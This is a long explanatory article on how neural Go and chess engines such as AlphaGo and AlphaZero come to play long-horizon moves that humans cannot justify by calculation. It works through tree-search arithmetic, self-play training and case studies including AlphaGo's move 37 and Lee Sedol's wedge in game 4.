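# How neural game engines find moves that people cannot justify by calculation

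## How people and neural engines choose a move

Go and chess are two-player board games in which the players take turns, with no dice or hidden information. A neural game engine is a program that plays such a game using a neural network, a large system of adjustable numbers that engineers tune on examples until its outputs fit them. AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, beat the European Go champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. AlphaZero, which was developed from AlphaGo, reached superhuman strength at chess in 2017. Engines like these sometimes play a long-horizon move, one whose value shows only many moves later and which a strong human could not have justified at the time by calculation, that is, by working through concrete sequences of moves and replies. The best-known example is AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game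 against Lee.

### Two games too large to calculate

Go players place black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. A stone stays in place unless the opponent captures it by filling every empty point next to its group. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Chess players move six kinds of piece on a board of 64 squares and try to trap the enemy king. Many chess games end in a draw. In both games, a half-move, or ply, is one move by one player.

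Every position in games like chess and Go has a true result under perfect play. In principle, anyone could find it by working backwards from the end of every possible game, but there are far too many possible games. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, gives about 35 legal moves per position and 80 half-moves per game for chess, and about 250 and 150 for Go. That makes roughly 10^123 sequences of moves for chess and 10^360 for Go. These figures are rough, and *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025), a study of chess with shuffled starting positions, notes that 35 is a figure for the middlegame. Different sequences can lead to the same position, so there are fewer positions than sequences, about 10^47 in chess and 10^170 in Go according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026).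 Each of the 361 points on a Go board is empty, black or white, so there are at most 3^361 arrangements, or about 1.74 × 10^172 according to MathWorld, an online mathematics encyclopedia. A little over one per cent of them are legal.

Faster computers do not help much. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that Stockfish, the strongest conventional chess program of its day, examined 70 million positions a second in tests against AlphaZero. At that speed, examining every continuation from a middlegame position would take about 26 seconds to a depth of six half-moves and about 1,500 years to a depth of twelve. Real programs search deeper only by skipping nearly all continuations.

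Exact answers are known only for small cases. A tablebase is a database that gives the true result of every chess position with few pieces. Programmers build one backwards, starting from all the checkmates those pieces allow and repeatedly marking the positions that lead to ones already marked. *Estimating Total Search Space Size for Specific Piece Sets in Chess* (2018) noted that there were none yet for eight or more pieces, and a game of chess starts with 32. In Go, a program solved the five-by-five board in 2002 (Black takes everything), but the full board has more than fourteen times as many points.

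### How far people calculate

Human foresight is hard to measure in chess because researchers have struggled to build models that predict an individual player's moves. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a smaller game, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules take a minute to learn, but the game has about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions, too many to memorise.

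The researchers fitted a computer model to each participant's moves. The model gives each position a rough score by counting simple patterns of pieces. It then searches continuations, repeatedly extending the line that currently looks best for both sides and dropping branches that score badly. It also leaves out patterns at random, because people overlook them. The model predicted 40.8% of participants' choices on moves not used in the fitting. In an eye-tracking experiment with ten people, the squares its search visited matched fairly well the squares they looked at. The study defines planning depth as the length, in half-moves, of the principal variation, which is the line of best play for both sides in the fitted model's search tree.

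Planning depth came out at four to six half-moves and rose with practice. Over five sessions, thirty people planned about a quarter of a half-move deeper with each session and gained a total of 90 points on the Elo scale, a rating scale on which a 90-point lead means an expected score of about 63%. Van Opheusden and colleagues credited 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. Better judgement of positions contributed nothing in the laboratory, although judgement did improve among 1,000 users of a phone version, who had started with worse judgement.

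The estimated depth of four to six is uncertain, partly because it does not match what participants reported about themselves and earlier studies found lower numbers. The model adds noise at each step along a line, so the plan it attributes to a person is definite for the first few moves and vague after that. It also sometimes keeps searching when further search could not change its choice, whereas people tend to stop. When the researchers added a stopping rule, the estimated depth fell. A later study, *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, used the fitted model to represent an experienced player and put its depth at about five. None of this evidence comes from chess or Go, where van Opheusden and colleagues only speculate that search and attention improve with expertise in the same way.

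There is also no fixed limit to how many moves ahead people can read. Go players learn early to read a ladder, a chase across the board in which one side keeps threatening capture and the other has only one way to escape each time. They can follow it for dozens of half-moves because there is almost no branching. They can't read that far when each turn offers several reasonable choices. With three choices at every turn, forty half-moves produce about 12 billion billion lines. A long-horizon move usually comes in this kind of open position, where neither side has to answer anything in particular.

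### Intuition as recognition

Strong players nevertheless choose good moves in open positions, often within seconds. They use intuition, judging a position or move without working through its consequences. The best-known account of intuition comes from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, who wrote in *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." A cue in the situation gives the expert access to stored information, which supplies the answer. The expert cannot explain the answer for the same reason that people cannot list the features by which they recognise a friend's face. In both cases, people are aware of recognising something but have no access to the process behind it.

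Simon thought this ordinary enough to write as a computer program made of rules of the form "if this cue, then this action", and he saw no conflict between recognition and analysis. In his example, a chess master looks ahead a good deal in a tournament. When playing several weaker opponents at once, the same master hardly looks ahead at all, picks moves by recognising the weaknesses the opponents have created, and plays only a little worse. Simon gave no figures for this comparison and presented it as something chess players know.

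Psychologists still argue over whether expertise comes mostly from pattern recognition or from look-ahead search, a question Gobet and Waters (2023) raise in *Searching for answers*, their commentary on the four-in-a-row study. The study suggests that the two reinforce each other. Its stronger players were better at rebuilding from memory exactly the patterns that the model uses to score a position, and van Opheusden and colleagues propose that quicker recognition lets a player assess more positions in the same time and so plan deeper. Another of their experiments is consistent with Simon's chess master. When players had 20 seconds a move instead of 5, they planned further ahead but did not play measurably better, apparently because they also overlooked more.

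### Out of reach at the board, or uncheckable afterwards

"Beyond human calculation" can mean two things, and arguments about engine moves often slide from one to the other.

Some moves can be justified by calculation, but not during a game, when the clock is running and the player may not touch the pieces. For example, a sacrifice may force checkmate in fifteen moves through a line that nobody would find in time. An analyst with a week and a spare board could write down every defence and show that each one fails, because the tree of possible moves is large but finite.

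Some moves may be impossible to check even in later analysis. For example, a quiet stone on the side of a Go board might make a distant group slightly safer sixty moves later. An analyst can follow a hundred continuations from it, but each stops at a position that somebody still has to judge, and more time only produces more such positions. Winning the game does not prove the move was good either, since the opponent may have lost because of a mistake elsewhere.

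Asking the engine to justify a move helps less than it seems to. A tablebase proves the result of a position but gives no reasons, and outside the tablebase's range an engine gives only an estimate. Every Go position is won or lost under perfect play, so a 60% chance for Black can only be a forecast of how often Black would win if players like the engine continued from there. Silver and colleagues write in the AlphaGo paper that they would ideally have estimated the value under perfect play, but in practice they estimated it under their own strongest policy. The same applies to chess, which experts believe is a draw under perfect play. If they are right, the slightly higher chances an engine gives White in the opening reflect the results of fallible players, including the engine itself.

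### What the network computes

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer is a set of numbers, called activations, that the network calculates from the numbers in the layer before. AlphaGo Zero, the version of AlphaGo that learned without human games, is a good example because *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes every part of it. Its input is a stack of 17 grids, each 19 by 19 and filled with ones and zeros. Eight grids show the player's own stones now and at the seven previous steps, eight show the opponent's stones at the same steps, and one shows whose turn it is. The network needs the earlier positions because the rules forbid repeating a position.

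Each of the network's middle layers holds 256 numbers for every point on the board, each computed from the three-by-three neighbourhood of that point in the previous layer. Information therefore spreads by one line per layer and takes 18 layers to cross the board. The smaller version of AlphaGo Zero has 39 such layers and the larger one 79. Most of them are grouped in pairs, and each pair adds its output to its input, so the network gradually revises a single description of the position from start to finish.

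The policy network gives each legal move a probability of being chosen, and a move's probability before any search is called its prior. The value network estimates who will win, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. AlphaGo had two separate networks, which DeepMind (2017) merged in AlphaGo Zero into one network with two outputs that share all but the last few layers. A program can also play the move with the highest policy probability without searching, which engineers call playing from the raw network.

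The meaning of a prior depends on how the network was trained. The AlphaGo team trained its policy network on about 30 million positions from games on an online Go server, until it predicted the expert's move 57% of the time. A very low prior in AlphaGo thus meant that a strong human would hardly ever play the move. In AlphaGo Zero, a low prior means that the engine's own earlier searches rarely favored similar moves. The AlphaGo team also trained a stronger policy by having the network that imitated humans play games and rewarding it for winning. The stronger policy beat the original more than 80% of the time but guided the search less well. Silver and colleagues suppose that this was because humans spread their attention over several promising moves, while the stronger policy concentrated on one.

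### One round of tree search

Monte Carlo tree search gradually builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. For each move in the tree, the program stores its prior P, its visit count n, and its average win estimate Q.

A round starts at the current position and goes down the tree. At each position it passes, the program picks the move with the largest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

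where N is the total number of visits to all the moves from that position and c is a constant that the engineers choose. Q rewards moves that have done well so far. The rest of the formula is a bonus for moves the search has neglected. It is large for moves with a high prior, shrinks each time the search visits the move, and grows slowly while the visits go elsewhere.

The round eventually reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, and the program runs the network on it once. The policy output supplies priors for the new position's moves, and the value output supplies an evaluation of the position. To finish the round, the program adds one visit to every move along the path and sets each move's Q to the average of the evaluations from all the rounds that have passed through it, counted from the point of view of the player who made the move. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 rounds for each move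 of its training games, in about 0.4 seconds. AlphaGo in 2016 also played each new position out to the end with fast, crude moves and gave the result the same weight as the network's evaluation.

When time is up, the program plays the move it has visited most. Visit counts are more reliable than average evaluations, since a move's average may be high because of a few lucky evaluations.

The search applies the same rule to the opponent's replies. If a tempting move has one strong answer, the search visits that answer more and more because it does well for the opponent, and the tempting move's average falls. With unlimited rounds, the choice would converge on perfect play. Real searches stop far short of that, and their strength comes from skipping unpromising moves. AlphaZero searched 80,000 chess positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million and lost none of the 100 games in their main match.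 Silver and colleagues call this selectivity "arguably a more 'human-like' approach".

### A familiar move and a strange one

An example with invented numbers shows how the rule treats a move to which the policy network gives almost no probability. In this example, c is 1.5 and win estimates range from 0 to 1. A familiar move has a prior of 0.40 and a steady win estimate of 0.52. A strange move has a prior of 0.0001, and because the search has never tried it, the program assumes a win estimate of 0.50. (AlphaGo Zero did the equivalent by starting untried moves at 0 on a scale from −1 to 1.) All the other moves are clearly worse, so the familiar move gets almost every visit.

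| Rounds so far | Score of the familiar move | Score of the strange move |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5794 | 0.5015 |
| 1,600 | 0.5350 | 0.5060 |
| 10,000 | 0.5260 | 0.5150 |
| 25,000 | 0.5238 | 0.5237 |

The familiar move's bonus shrinks as the search visits that move, while the strange move's bonus slowly grows. Just after 25,000 rounds, the strange move's score overtakes the familiar move's, and the search examines the strange move for the first time.

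The next step depends on the first evaluation of the strange move. If it is 0.60, the strange move scores about 0.61 in the next round and the familiar move 0.52, so the search tries the strange move again and keeps doing so while its average stays high enough. The strange move still needs some 25,000 more rounds to overtake the familiar move in visits, so an engine that stopped at round 40,000 would play the familiar one. To guard against this, the match version of AlphaGo searched for longer when the most visited move and the best-scoring move differed. If the first evaluation is only 0.50, the search drops the strange move and does not return to it until about round 86,000.

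The round in which the engine first tries the move depends heavily on the settings. AlphaGo's constant was 5 on a scale from −1 to 1, equivalent to 2.5 on the scale used here, and would make the first try come earlier, at about round 13,000. An engine that scored untried moves as lost, at 0 instead of 0.50, would not try the move until about round 12 million. The time needed also depends on the hardware. At AlphaZero's speed in chess, 25,000 rounds take about a third of a second.

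A tiny prior delays the search of a move but does not prevent it. The larger obstacle for a long-horizon move is that its benefit lies dozens of half-moves beyond the edge of the tree, so no line that the search examines will reach it. The estimate of 0.60 can only come from the value network's evaluation of a position where the benefit has not yet appeared.

### How self-play carries a result back a hundred moves

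AlphaGo Zero learned by self-play, that is, from games that the program played against itself. It started with random numbers in the network and so with random moves. For every position of every game it stored the share of visits that the search had given each move, and, once the game was over, who had won. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the final result, 1 or −1, and v is the value network's estimate; π stands for the search's visit shares and p for the policy network's priors. The left-hand term pulls the value towards the results of games, and the right-hand term pulls the priors towards what the search preferred. The improved network guided the next searches, which produced better games. In the first version of the program a new network took over only after winning more than 55% of a 400-game trial against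 the old one. Training ran for three days and 4.9 million games.

Training therefore teaches the policy to favour immediately the moves that a long search came to favour. If a strange move ends up with half the visits in a position, training pulls its prior from almost nothing towards one half, and also raises the priors of similar moves in similar positions. But by the arithmetic above, a move with a prior of 0.0001 would never get a visit in a search of 1,600 rounds; it would need a prior of about 0.0006. To give such moves a chance, Silver and colleagues mixed random noise into the priors at the start of each training search, with a weight of one quarter. The noise falls mostly on a few moves at a time, so it occasionally lifts a very low prior to a few per cent. The search then tests the move properly and discards it if it is bad.

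The network learns to value a position from the game's final result, which may come many moves later. If Black places a stone on an empty side of the board at half-move 40 and wins at half-move 140, the position at half-move 40 goes into the training data labelled "won". So does every other position in the game with Black to move, while those with White to move are labelled "lost". The labels don't show which move decided the game, and it may have been a blunder at half-move 120. The network therefore learns almost nothing from one game. But if 10,000 games contain such a stone and Black wins 5,400 of them, the estimate with the smallest squared error is the average result, 0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1, or a 54% chance of winning. Both sides make late blunders, which largely cancel out. The chance error in a sample of that size is about half a percentage point, and Black's four-point advantage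 is well above that. The network thus learns to rate the early position higher without needing to represent any of the 100 moves in between.

Hardly any position recurs 10,000 times, so the network has to pool results from similar positions, and its estimates are only as good as its measure of similarity. When the AlphaGo team trained the value network on complete human games, in which hundreds of nearly identical positions are labelled with the same result, it memorised the results. Its error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated 30 million self-play games and trained the network on a single position from each. The two errors were then almost equal, at 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

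Search lets accurate judgments spread from late positions to earlier ones in fewer stages. If a search looks about 15 half-moves deep and the value network already judges positions around half-move 125 well, a search at half-move 110 can reach those positions and steer towards the good ones. The policy network learns to prefer the same moves, both sides play better from half-move 110 onwards, and game results become a more reliable label for positions at that stage. Once the value network has learned from those labels, a search at half-move 95 benefits in the same way. About seven such stages lead from half-move 140 back to half-move 40, although no search looks 100 half-moves ahead. In practice, all the stages happen at once, with no clear boundaries between them. Silver and colleagues describe the loop as a form of policy iteration, an older method that alternates between improving a way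 of playing and measuring how well it does.

AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a different order from people. It discovered standard corner sequences on its own and later came to prefer variations that professionals had not known. Silver and colleagues found that it mastered ladders, which human beginners meet in their first lessons, only much later in training. A likely reason is that one stone on the far side of the board can decide whether a ladder works, so two positions that look almost the same can have opposite results. This makes ladders easier to learn by following the moves one at a time than by averaging over similar positions.

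## The moves to be explained: AlphaGo in Seoul and AlphaZero at chess

AlphaGo and Lee Sedol played five games in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016. Each side had two hours, followed by three 60-second overtime periods, and White received 7.5 points for moving second. AlphaGo won every game but the fourth. Most later discussion concerns AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game and Lee's move 78 in the fourth. Arguments about chess similarly cite AlphaZero's sacrifices against Stockfish.

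### The shoulder hit on the fifth line

AlphaGo played Black in the second game. At move 36 Lee placed a white stone at Q11, on the fourth line from the right-hand edge, to claim that side of the board. (Go players name a point by a letter for its column, leaving out I, and a number for its row, counted from the bottom.) AlphaGo answered at P10, diagonally next to Lee's stone and one line nearer the centre. This kind of move, called a shoulder hit, presses a stone towards the edge. Players usually make it from the fourth line, against a stone on the third.

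Baker and Fan (2017), in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, quote the Go proverb that there is influence on the fourth line, territory on the third, and only defeat on the second. Players can count territory, but they can only estimate influence, which is the effect of stones on the area around them. A player who lets the opponent build a wall on the third line concedes two points for every row of its length, and a wall on the fourth line encloses three. AlphaGo's move at P10 therefore risked conceding three points per row for influence instead of the usual two. It also did so near the edge, where the outer three lines hold 192 of the board's 361 points. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who watched the game live, wrote in *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* that P10 first looked to him like a beginner's move, because White could reply at Q10 and secure the whole right side.

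Michael Redmond, a professional of the top rank, 9 dan, was commentating in English and thought somebody had transmitted the wrong move. He said a more normal move would be P7, in support of the black stones at the lower right. Fan Hui told Wired, "I've never seen a human play this move", a remark Snell (2016) repeats in *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go*. Lee left his chair with his clock running and, by Regan's account, used more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes before replying.

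### What the stone did later

Lee played P11 instead of taking Q10 because he felt he had to defend the upper side. AlphaGo extended to O10, Lee played N12, and AlphaGo then left the area for the lower left. Neither player had captured anything. David Wu, the main developer of KataGo, a strong open-source Go engine, commented on the move in the online discussion *What was so great about Move 37*. He thinks the position has no critical tactics to solve and that the shapes each plausible variation leads to are obvious. In his view, a player chooses the move only on a feeling that those shapes will be good to have over the next 50 to 100 moves.

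At move 63 AlphaGo took Q10, the point from which Lee could have closed the side, and Lee answered one line nearer the edge. At move 69 AlphaGo played P7, the move Redmond had wanted at move 37. Regan writes that in the closing phase Lee had to hold a border two lines further back than the one he could have built at Q10. By move 112 a fight that had started on the left had spread to within two points of AlphaGo's stone at O10.

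On the day of the game, Anders Kierulf, who writes Go software, pointed to a different benefit in *AlphaGo Don't Care* (2016). At move 15 AlphaGo had played a peep, a threat to cut two stones apart, which players normally save for much later. Kierulf argued that a stone added at move 29 and the shoulder hit at move 37 made the early peep work, and that AlphaGo ended up with ten points of territory there.

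All of this is hindsight, and the game went on for another 174 half-moves after move 37, long enough for almost any stone near the middle of the board to turn out to be useful for something. Observers also disagreed about whether the move decided the game. Lee said that he had never felt ahead, according to American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016). Regan, however, cites an expert commentary in which Lee was ahead for several stretches, and concludes that the move hurt Lee's morale but did not win the game. The Korean professional Yoo Changhyuk blamed Lee's mistakes in overtime, in a comment printed in Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016).

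### One in ten thousand

Much of move 37's fame comes from the one-in-ten-thousand probability that AlphaGo assigned to it. Cade Metz reported in WIRED shortly after the match that David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, had found the figure when he looked back at the program's calculations. It is a prior from a network trained to imitate people, so it estimates how likely a human was to play the move (P10) in that position, as Gigaom's *AI Minute* explains. Google DeepMind has since written of a "1 in 10,000 chance of being used", which readers could easily take for the chance that AlphaGo would play the move.

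About 325 points on the board were empty at the time, so a stone placed at random would have landed on P10 about thirty times as often as the network's estimate for a human player. Silver and colleagues trained the network on positions from KGS Go Server games between players ranked 6 to 9 dan, so the estimate applies mostly to strong amateurs. The probability for a professional may have been different, although the reactions of Redmond and Fan suggest that it was also very small. A network has few examples from which to learn the exact probability of such a rare move, so one in ten thousand is best read as "almost never".

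The prior does not measure how good the move was. A move with such a low prior gets its first visit late in a search and overtakes its rivals only if its average result is better. In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey infers that the search must have given the move a very high value. The inference is broadly sound, but "very high" may be too strong, because a lead of a few percentage points is enough if the search has time left after the familiar moves' bonuses have shrunk. In AlphaGo, the evidence in the move's favor beyond the prior could only have come from the value network, the fast games that the program played out to the end, or both.

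DeepMind has not published the data that would settle which. It has not released the visit counts or average values for P10 and its rivals, or the separate scores that P10 received from the value network and the played-out games. It is also unclear how long the search ran before P10 took the lead. Bailey also asks whether the same trained program would have chosen P10 every time. The fast games contained random moves, so two searches from the same position could differ. If the leading candidates were nearly equal, chance may have helped decide between them. Running the search a few hundred more times from move 36 would answer this.

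### What the professionals and KataGo made of AlphaGo's moves

In September 2016 DeepMind published commentaries on the five match games and three games that AlphaGo had played against itself. Fan Hui wrote them with the help of Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, two world champions. The commentaries included some of AlphaGo's assessments during play (Garlock, 2016, *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”*), so readers can compare what very strong players felt about a position with what AlphaGo estimated.

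AlphaGo's estimates could differ widely from the judgments of professional players. In one of the self-play games, Gu and Zhou thought White was winning so easily by about move 97 that they called the game one-sided. AlphaGo put White's chances at 51.5%. Fan, in *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, relates that the two champions sighed when he told them, and said that in their own games a sure advantage had often vanished after a few soft moves. By move 106 the estimate favoured Black, at 56%. White eventually won after a small move at 136 that AlphaGo, playing both sides, seems not to have anticipated. White's estimated chances began to rise as soon as it played the move and reached 65% within a few moves. Even with one or two minutes per move, then, an engine could overlook an important resource.

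Sometimes the professionals could explain a move as soon as they saw it. In the fifth game against Lee, AlphaGo jumped towards the centre at move 40. Fan writes in *Challenge Match* that nobody had imagined the move and that everyone agreed with it afterwards. It loosely connected White's groups on the left and right, limited Black at the top and began to enclose the centre. The professionals admired other moves but couldn't explain them. After working through many variations of a strange corner attachment at move 20 of the self-play game, the three professionals had "not reached a definite conclusion" about whether it was good.

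The commentaries also print some of the lines that AlphaGo predicted. One runs for 69 moves, and Gu and Zhou found every move in it reasonable. It comes from the approach to the endgame, which Fan calls the easiest stage to calculate, so it doesn't show how far ahead the program could calculate on an open board at move 37. Fan writes that he believes AlphaGo deeply calculated an exchange in the middle of the same game, "but sadly we cannot see its internal variations".

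In 2019 AI Sensei, a website that offers computer analysis of Go games, ran the second game through another engine, KataGo. KataGo would have made one other exchange of moves first and then played the same shoulder hit (*AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)*, 2019).

Wu is less impressed by move 37 than its reputation would suggest. Ten years after the match, DeepMind's co-founder still singled it out as the creative play that showed what AI could do (Hassabis, 2026, *From games to biology and beyond*). But Wu notes that modern engines' evaluations hardly change over that move and the two or three around it. Lee's reply was fine too, and both players had other options that were about equally good. Wu places the move on a continuum with the surprising moves that top professionals play and strong amateurs would not consider.

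He also reports that a recent KataGo network, before any search, gives the move a probability of about 25%, which is 2,500 times AlphaGo's figure. The figures differ because AlphaGo's policy network learned to predict human moves, while KataGo's learned to predict the moves chosen by its own earlier searches. AlphaGo's figure of one in ten thousand therefore reflects human habit in 2016 far more than any difficulty in the position.

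### Lee's wedge in game 4

Three days after move 37, Lee played a move to which AlphaGo's policy network gave an equally low probability. He was playing White and was behind when he placed move 78 at L11, wedged between two black stones in the middle of the board. AlphaGo replied at K10 after about a minute, its usual time, and resigned at move 180.

Players worked through the position in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a long thread on a Go forum. One of them quotes a message Demis Hassabis sent during the game, saying that the mistake was at move 79 but AlphaGo only "realised" it at around move 87. Hassabis explained in another message that he was referring to the output of the value network, which was still about 70% at move 79 and fell sharply at move 87. For eight half-moves, the program chose moves using an estimate that was badly wrong.

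The participants also report Hassabis's statement that the program had given the wedge a probability below one in ten thousand. One of them suggests that AlphaGo had therefore hardly examined it in advance. Monte Carlo tree search can keep the relevant part of its tree from one move to the next, so the program has already done much of the analysis when its opponent plays a reply it rated likely, but almost none when the reply is one it rated unlikely. Another participant doubts that a longer search at move 79 would have helped, since the evaluation did not fall until much later. This second point is more convincing. Even if the search had tried the wedge earlier, the value network would still have rated the resulting position as good for Black, and the search would have returned to other replies. To find the danger, the program needed either to read many half-moves ahead accurately or to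 have a better value network.

Low priors had opposite results in the two games because the later evaluations differed. At move 37 the evaluations favored the unlikely move, so the search could still select it, but at move 78 they did not show the danger to AlphaGo.

The AlphaGo team first suspected a programming error. Silver cancelled the next day's outing so that the team could look for one, but they found nothing, according to IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025). Garlock (2016), in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, reports that Redmond called Lee's wedge "really brilliant" straight after the game. A day later, after reviewing the variations, Redmond was convinced that it did not work and had somehow provoked a fatal mistake. The professional Kim Myungwan and his co-commentator could find no way to make the wedge work against correct play, according to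 an early reply in the thread that apetresc (2016) opened on the day of the game, although Gu Li had reportedly called it divine.

The better answer for Black was L10, directly below the wedge stone, threatening to capture it. One participant reports that a professional commentator, An Younggil, said he had missed L10 while watching. The same participant later remarks that even beginners play such threats. If L10 refutes the wedge, Lee's move worked in practice because his opponent could not find the answer. Several players in the thread defend the move as a practical choice because they think White was losing anyway and the wedge gave Black the hardest problem available.

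### How much agreement between engines is worth

Later engines' evaluations support move 37 and cast doubt on move 78. How far they can be trusted depends on whether they are independent of AlphaGo's. *Revisiting Lee Sedol’s match 4 “God move” with Leela Zero* (2018) describes a small experiment in which two copies of Leela Zero, an open-source program that volunteers trained by AlphaGo Zero's method, played on from the position after move 78. The copy playing Black answered with the same moves that AlphaGo had chosen in Seoul. A participant in that discussion points out that the correct answer was L10, so a different network, trained on different games, had apparently made the same mistake. This shows how two engines can agree and both be wrong, although one trial with an early version is weak evidence.

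KataGo is similarly related to AlphaGo. It learns values from self-play and uses nearly the same search rule and training noise. If this way of learning causes a systematic error about some kind of position, both engines may share it. Go engines do have such errors.

AlphaGo's policy network was first trained on human games, while KataGo learned without any. Their agreement on move 37 therefore makes it unlikely that the choice was a quirk of AlphaGo's human examples or an accident of one training run. KataGo's network, trained years later, preferred the move before any search, which adds some weight to the agreement. But several moves were about equally good, so the agreement supports the claim that P10 was a good move but gives little support to the claim that it was the best one.

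Professionals can no longer provide a wholly independent check. Wu thinks any feeling they now have for such exchanges comes mainly from practising with engines and playing in the styles that followed AlphaGo. If a player who has absorbed KataGo's preferences approves of move 37, that is weaker evidence for the move than the same player's approval would have been in 2015.

### A group that died in game 5

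The fifth game in Seoul shows that a steady evaluation after an apparent blunder can also be right. Many live commentators had already seen that AlphaGo, playing White, had a chance to rescue a group of stones in a complicated fight, but at move 58 it made an exchange that killed the group instead. Redmond saw an earlier move, 48, as a mistake like the one in game 4.

Fan checked the data and found that the win rate had barely moved. Part of the reason became clear at move 60, when AlphaGo played in the corner. Black had previously had a refutation there, but it no longer worked because White could now use it to bring the dead stones back to life. By move 68 AlphaGo had a large profit along the bottom and a strong wall, and its estimated win rate was above 70%. Fan still thinks that a player looking for the best move would call the exchange foolish, and that AlphaGo may have missed a chance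 to end the game there. The value network's steady estimate was justified only in that White was not behind.

The value network's output stayed high after an apparent disaster in both games. It was wrong for eight half-moves in game 4, whereas the rest of game 5 supported it, and nobody could have distinguished the two cases by the output alone.

### AlphaZero gives up a knight

Chess makes it easier to see what a player has given up, because players count material in points. A pawn is worth one, a knight or bishop three, a rook five and the queen nine. A player who gives up material normally aims to win it back within a few moves, or to give checkmate. AlphaZero often went much longer without winning it back. *Game Changer* (2019), a study of its games by the grandmaster Matthew Sadler and the women's international master Natasha Regan, describes sacrifices made for time, space and lasting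 damage to the opponent's position. In an interview with MIT Technology Review, *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019), Silver said that AlphaZero showed "the essence of creativity".

One of the ten games printed in AlphaZero's 2017 paper is a clear example. AlphaZero had White against Stockfish, and each program had one minute a move. AlphaZero opened with a gambit that human players already knew, giving up a pawn. At move 15 it put a knight on h6, close to the black king, and three moves later Stockfish pushed a pawn that cut the knight off from the bishop defending it. AlphaZero could at least have taken a pawn with the knight before losing it, but it moved a rook to the open e-file instead, and the black king captured the knight.

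| Move | What happened | White's material balance |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | Black's king takes the knight | −4 |
| 26 | White's queen retreats to the corner, h1 | −4 |
| 30 | White's king steps up to g2; Black's queen takes a pawn | −5 |
| 39 | White's rook takes the rook on a8 | 0 |
| 54 | White's rook takes a second pawn in the endgame | +2 |

The moves in between are quiet. At move 26 AlphaZero withdrew its queen from near the enemy king to the corner, where it lined up behind a bishop on the long diagonal. At move 30 AlphaZero moved its king one square so that a rook could use h1, and let Stockfish take another pawn on the far side of the board. AlphaZero's queen and rook then faced the black king along the open h-file, and Black's queen had to return quickly to defend.

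In return for the knight, White had gained a position in which two of Black's pieces were out of play. Black's remaining knight did not leave its starting square until move 36, and the rook behind it never moved. Stockfish was ahead by a knight and two pawns, but it was defending its king without those two pieces. AlphaZero made the decisive move at move 36, when it played its queen to e6. Three moves later the queens were off the board, AlphaZero had captured the idle rook, and material was level. White's active rook then captured pawns until AlphaZero won at move 56.

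The play from the capture of the knight to the capture of the rook lasted 39 half-moves. Once the queen and rook were in place, a good player could have worked out the last few of these at the board. At move 19 there was no such sequence to find. If each side had only two reasonable choices at every turn, 39 half-moves would produce about 550 billion lines, and AlphaZero examined fewer than five million positions in a minute. Some of Black's replies were forced, which reduces the total, but the quiet moves left Stockfish with a free choice several times.

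The paper gives the moves without either program's evaluations, so we can only infer Stockfish's from its play. Stockfish then scored positions by human-written rules, in which material counted heavily and an exposed king lowered the score. It could search about four billion positions in its minute per move. At move 18 it went after the knight, and at move 30 it moved its queen away to take a pawn. An engine plays the move its search rates highest, so Stockfish had found nothing better for Black at those points than taking the material, though this does not show that it rated Black's position as winning.

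The result also does not prove that the sacrifice was sound, because a stronger defence might have held. Chess programmers objected that Stockfish had too little memory for storing positions in the 2017 match and that a fixed minute per move prevented it from spending longer on critical decisions. The match that Silver, Hubert and colleagues described in *Science* in 2018 addressed much of this criticism by giving Stockfish more memory and each side three hours a game. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games and lost six.

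## Four accounts of where such a move comes from

People have explained AlphaGo's preference for P10, and similar moves, in four ways. DeepMind never released the figures needed to settle the question for P10. Some credit the search, which can promote a move that the policy network rates very low. Others credit the judgement that the networks acquired in training, which many of them call intuition or creativity. A newer proposal is that a network works out future moves internally, before any search begins. The least favourable view is that the network has a vast number of habits that usually produce good moves but occasionally terrible ones.

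### The search overrules the first impression

David Silver said that AlphaGo discovered the merit of Move 37 "through its own process of introspection and analysis", according to *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016), a repost of the WIRED report. In the documentary *AlphaGo*, a member of the team similarly says that the program went beyond "its human guide", the network that imitated people. This second quotation comes from Coconote's *Exploring Go, AI, and AlphaGo's Impact*, a machine-made transcript of the film.

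On this account, the search chooses the move, and the networks mainly reduce the work it has to do. In Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Just Mastered Go, But One Game Still Gives AI Trouble*, Demis Hassabis explains that the policy network reduces the number of moves to look at and the value network reduces how deep the search has to go. The policy network initially gave P10 a probability near zero, but AlphaGo played it anyway, so something after that initial estimate must have changed the move's ranking.

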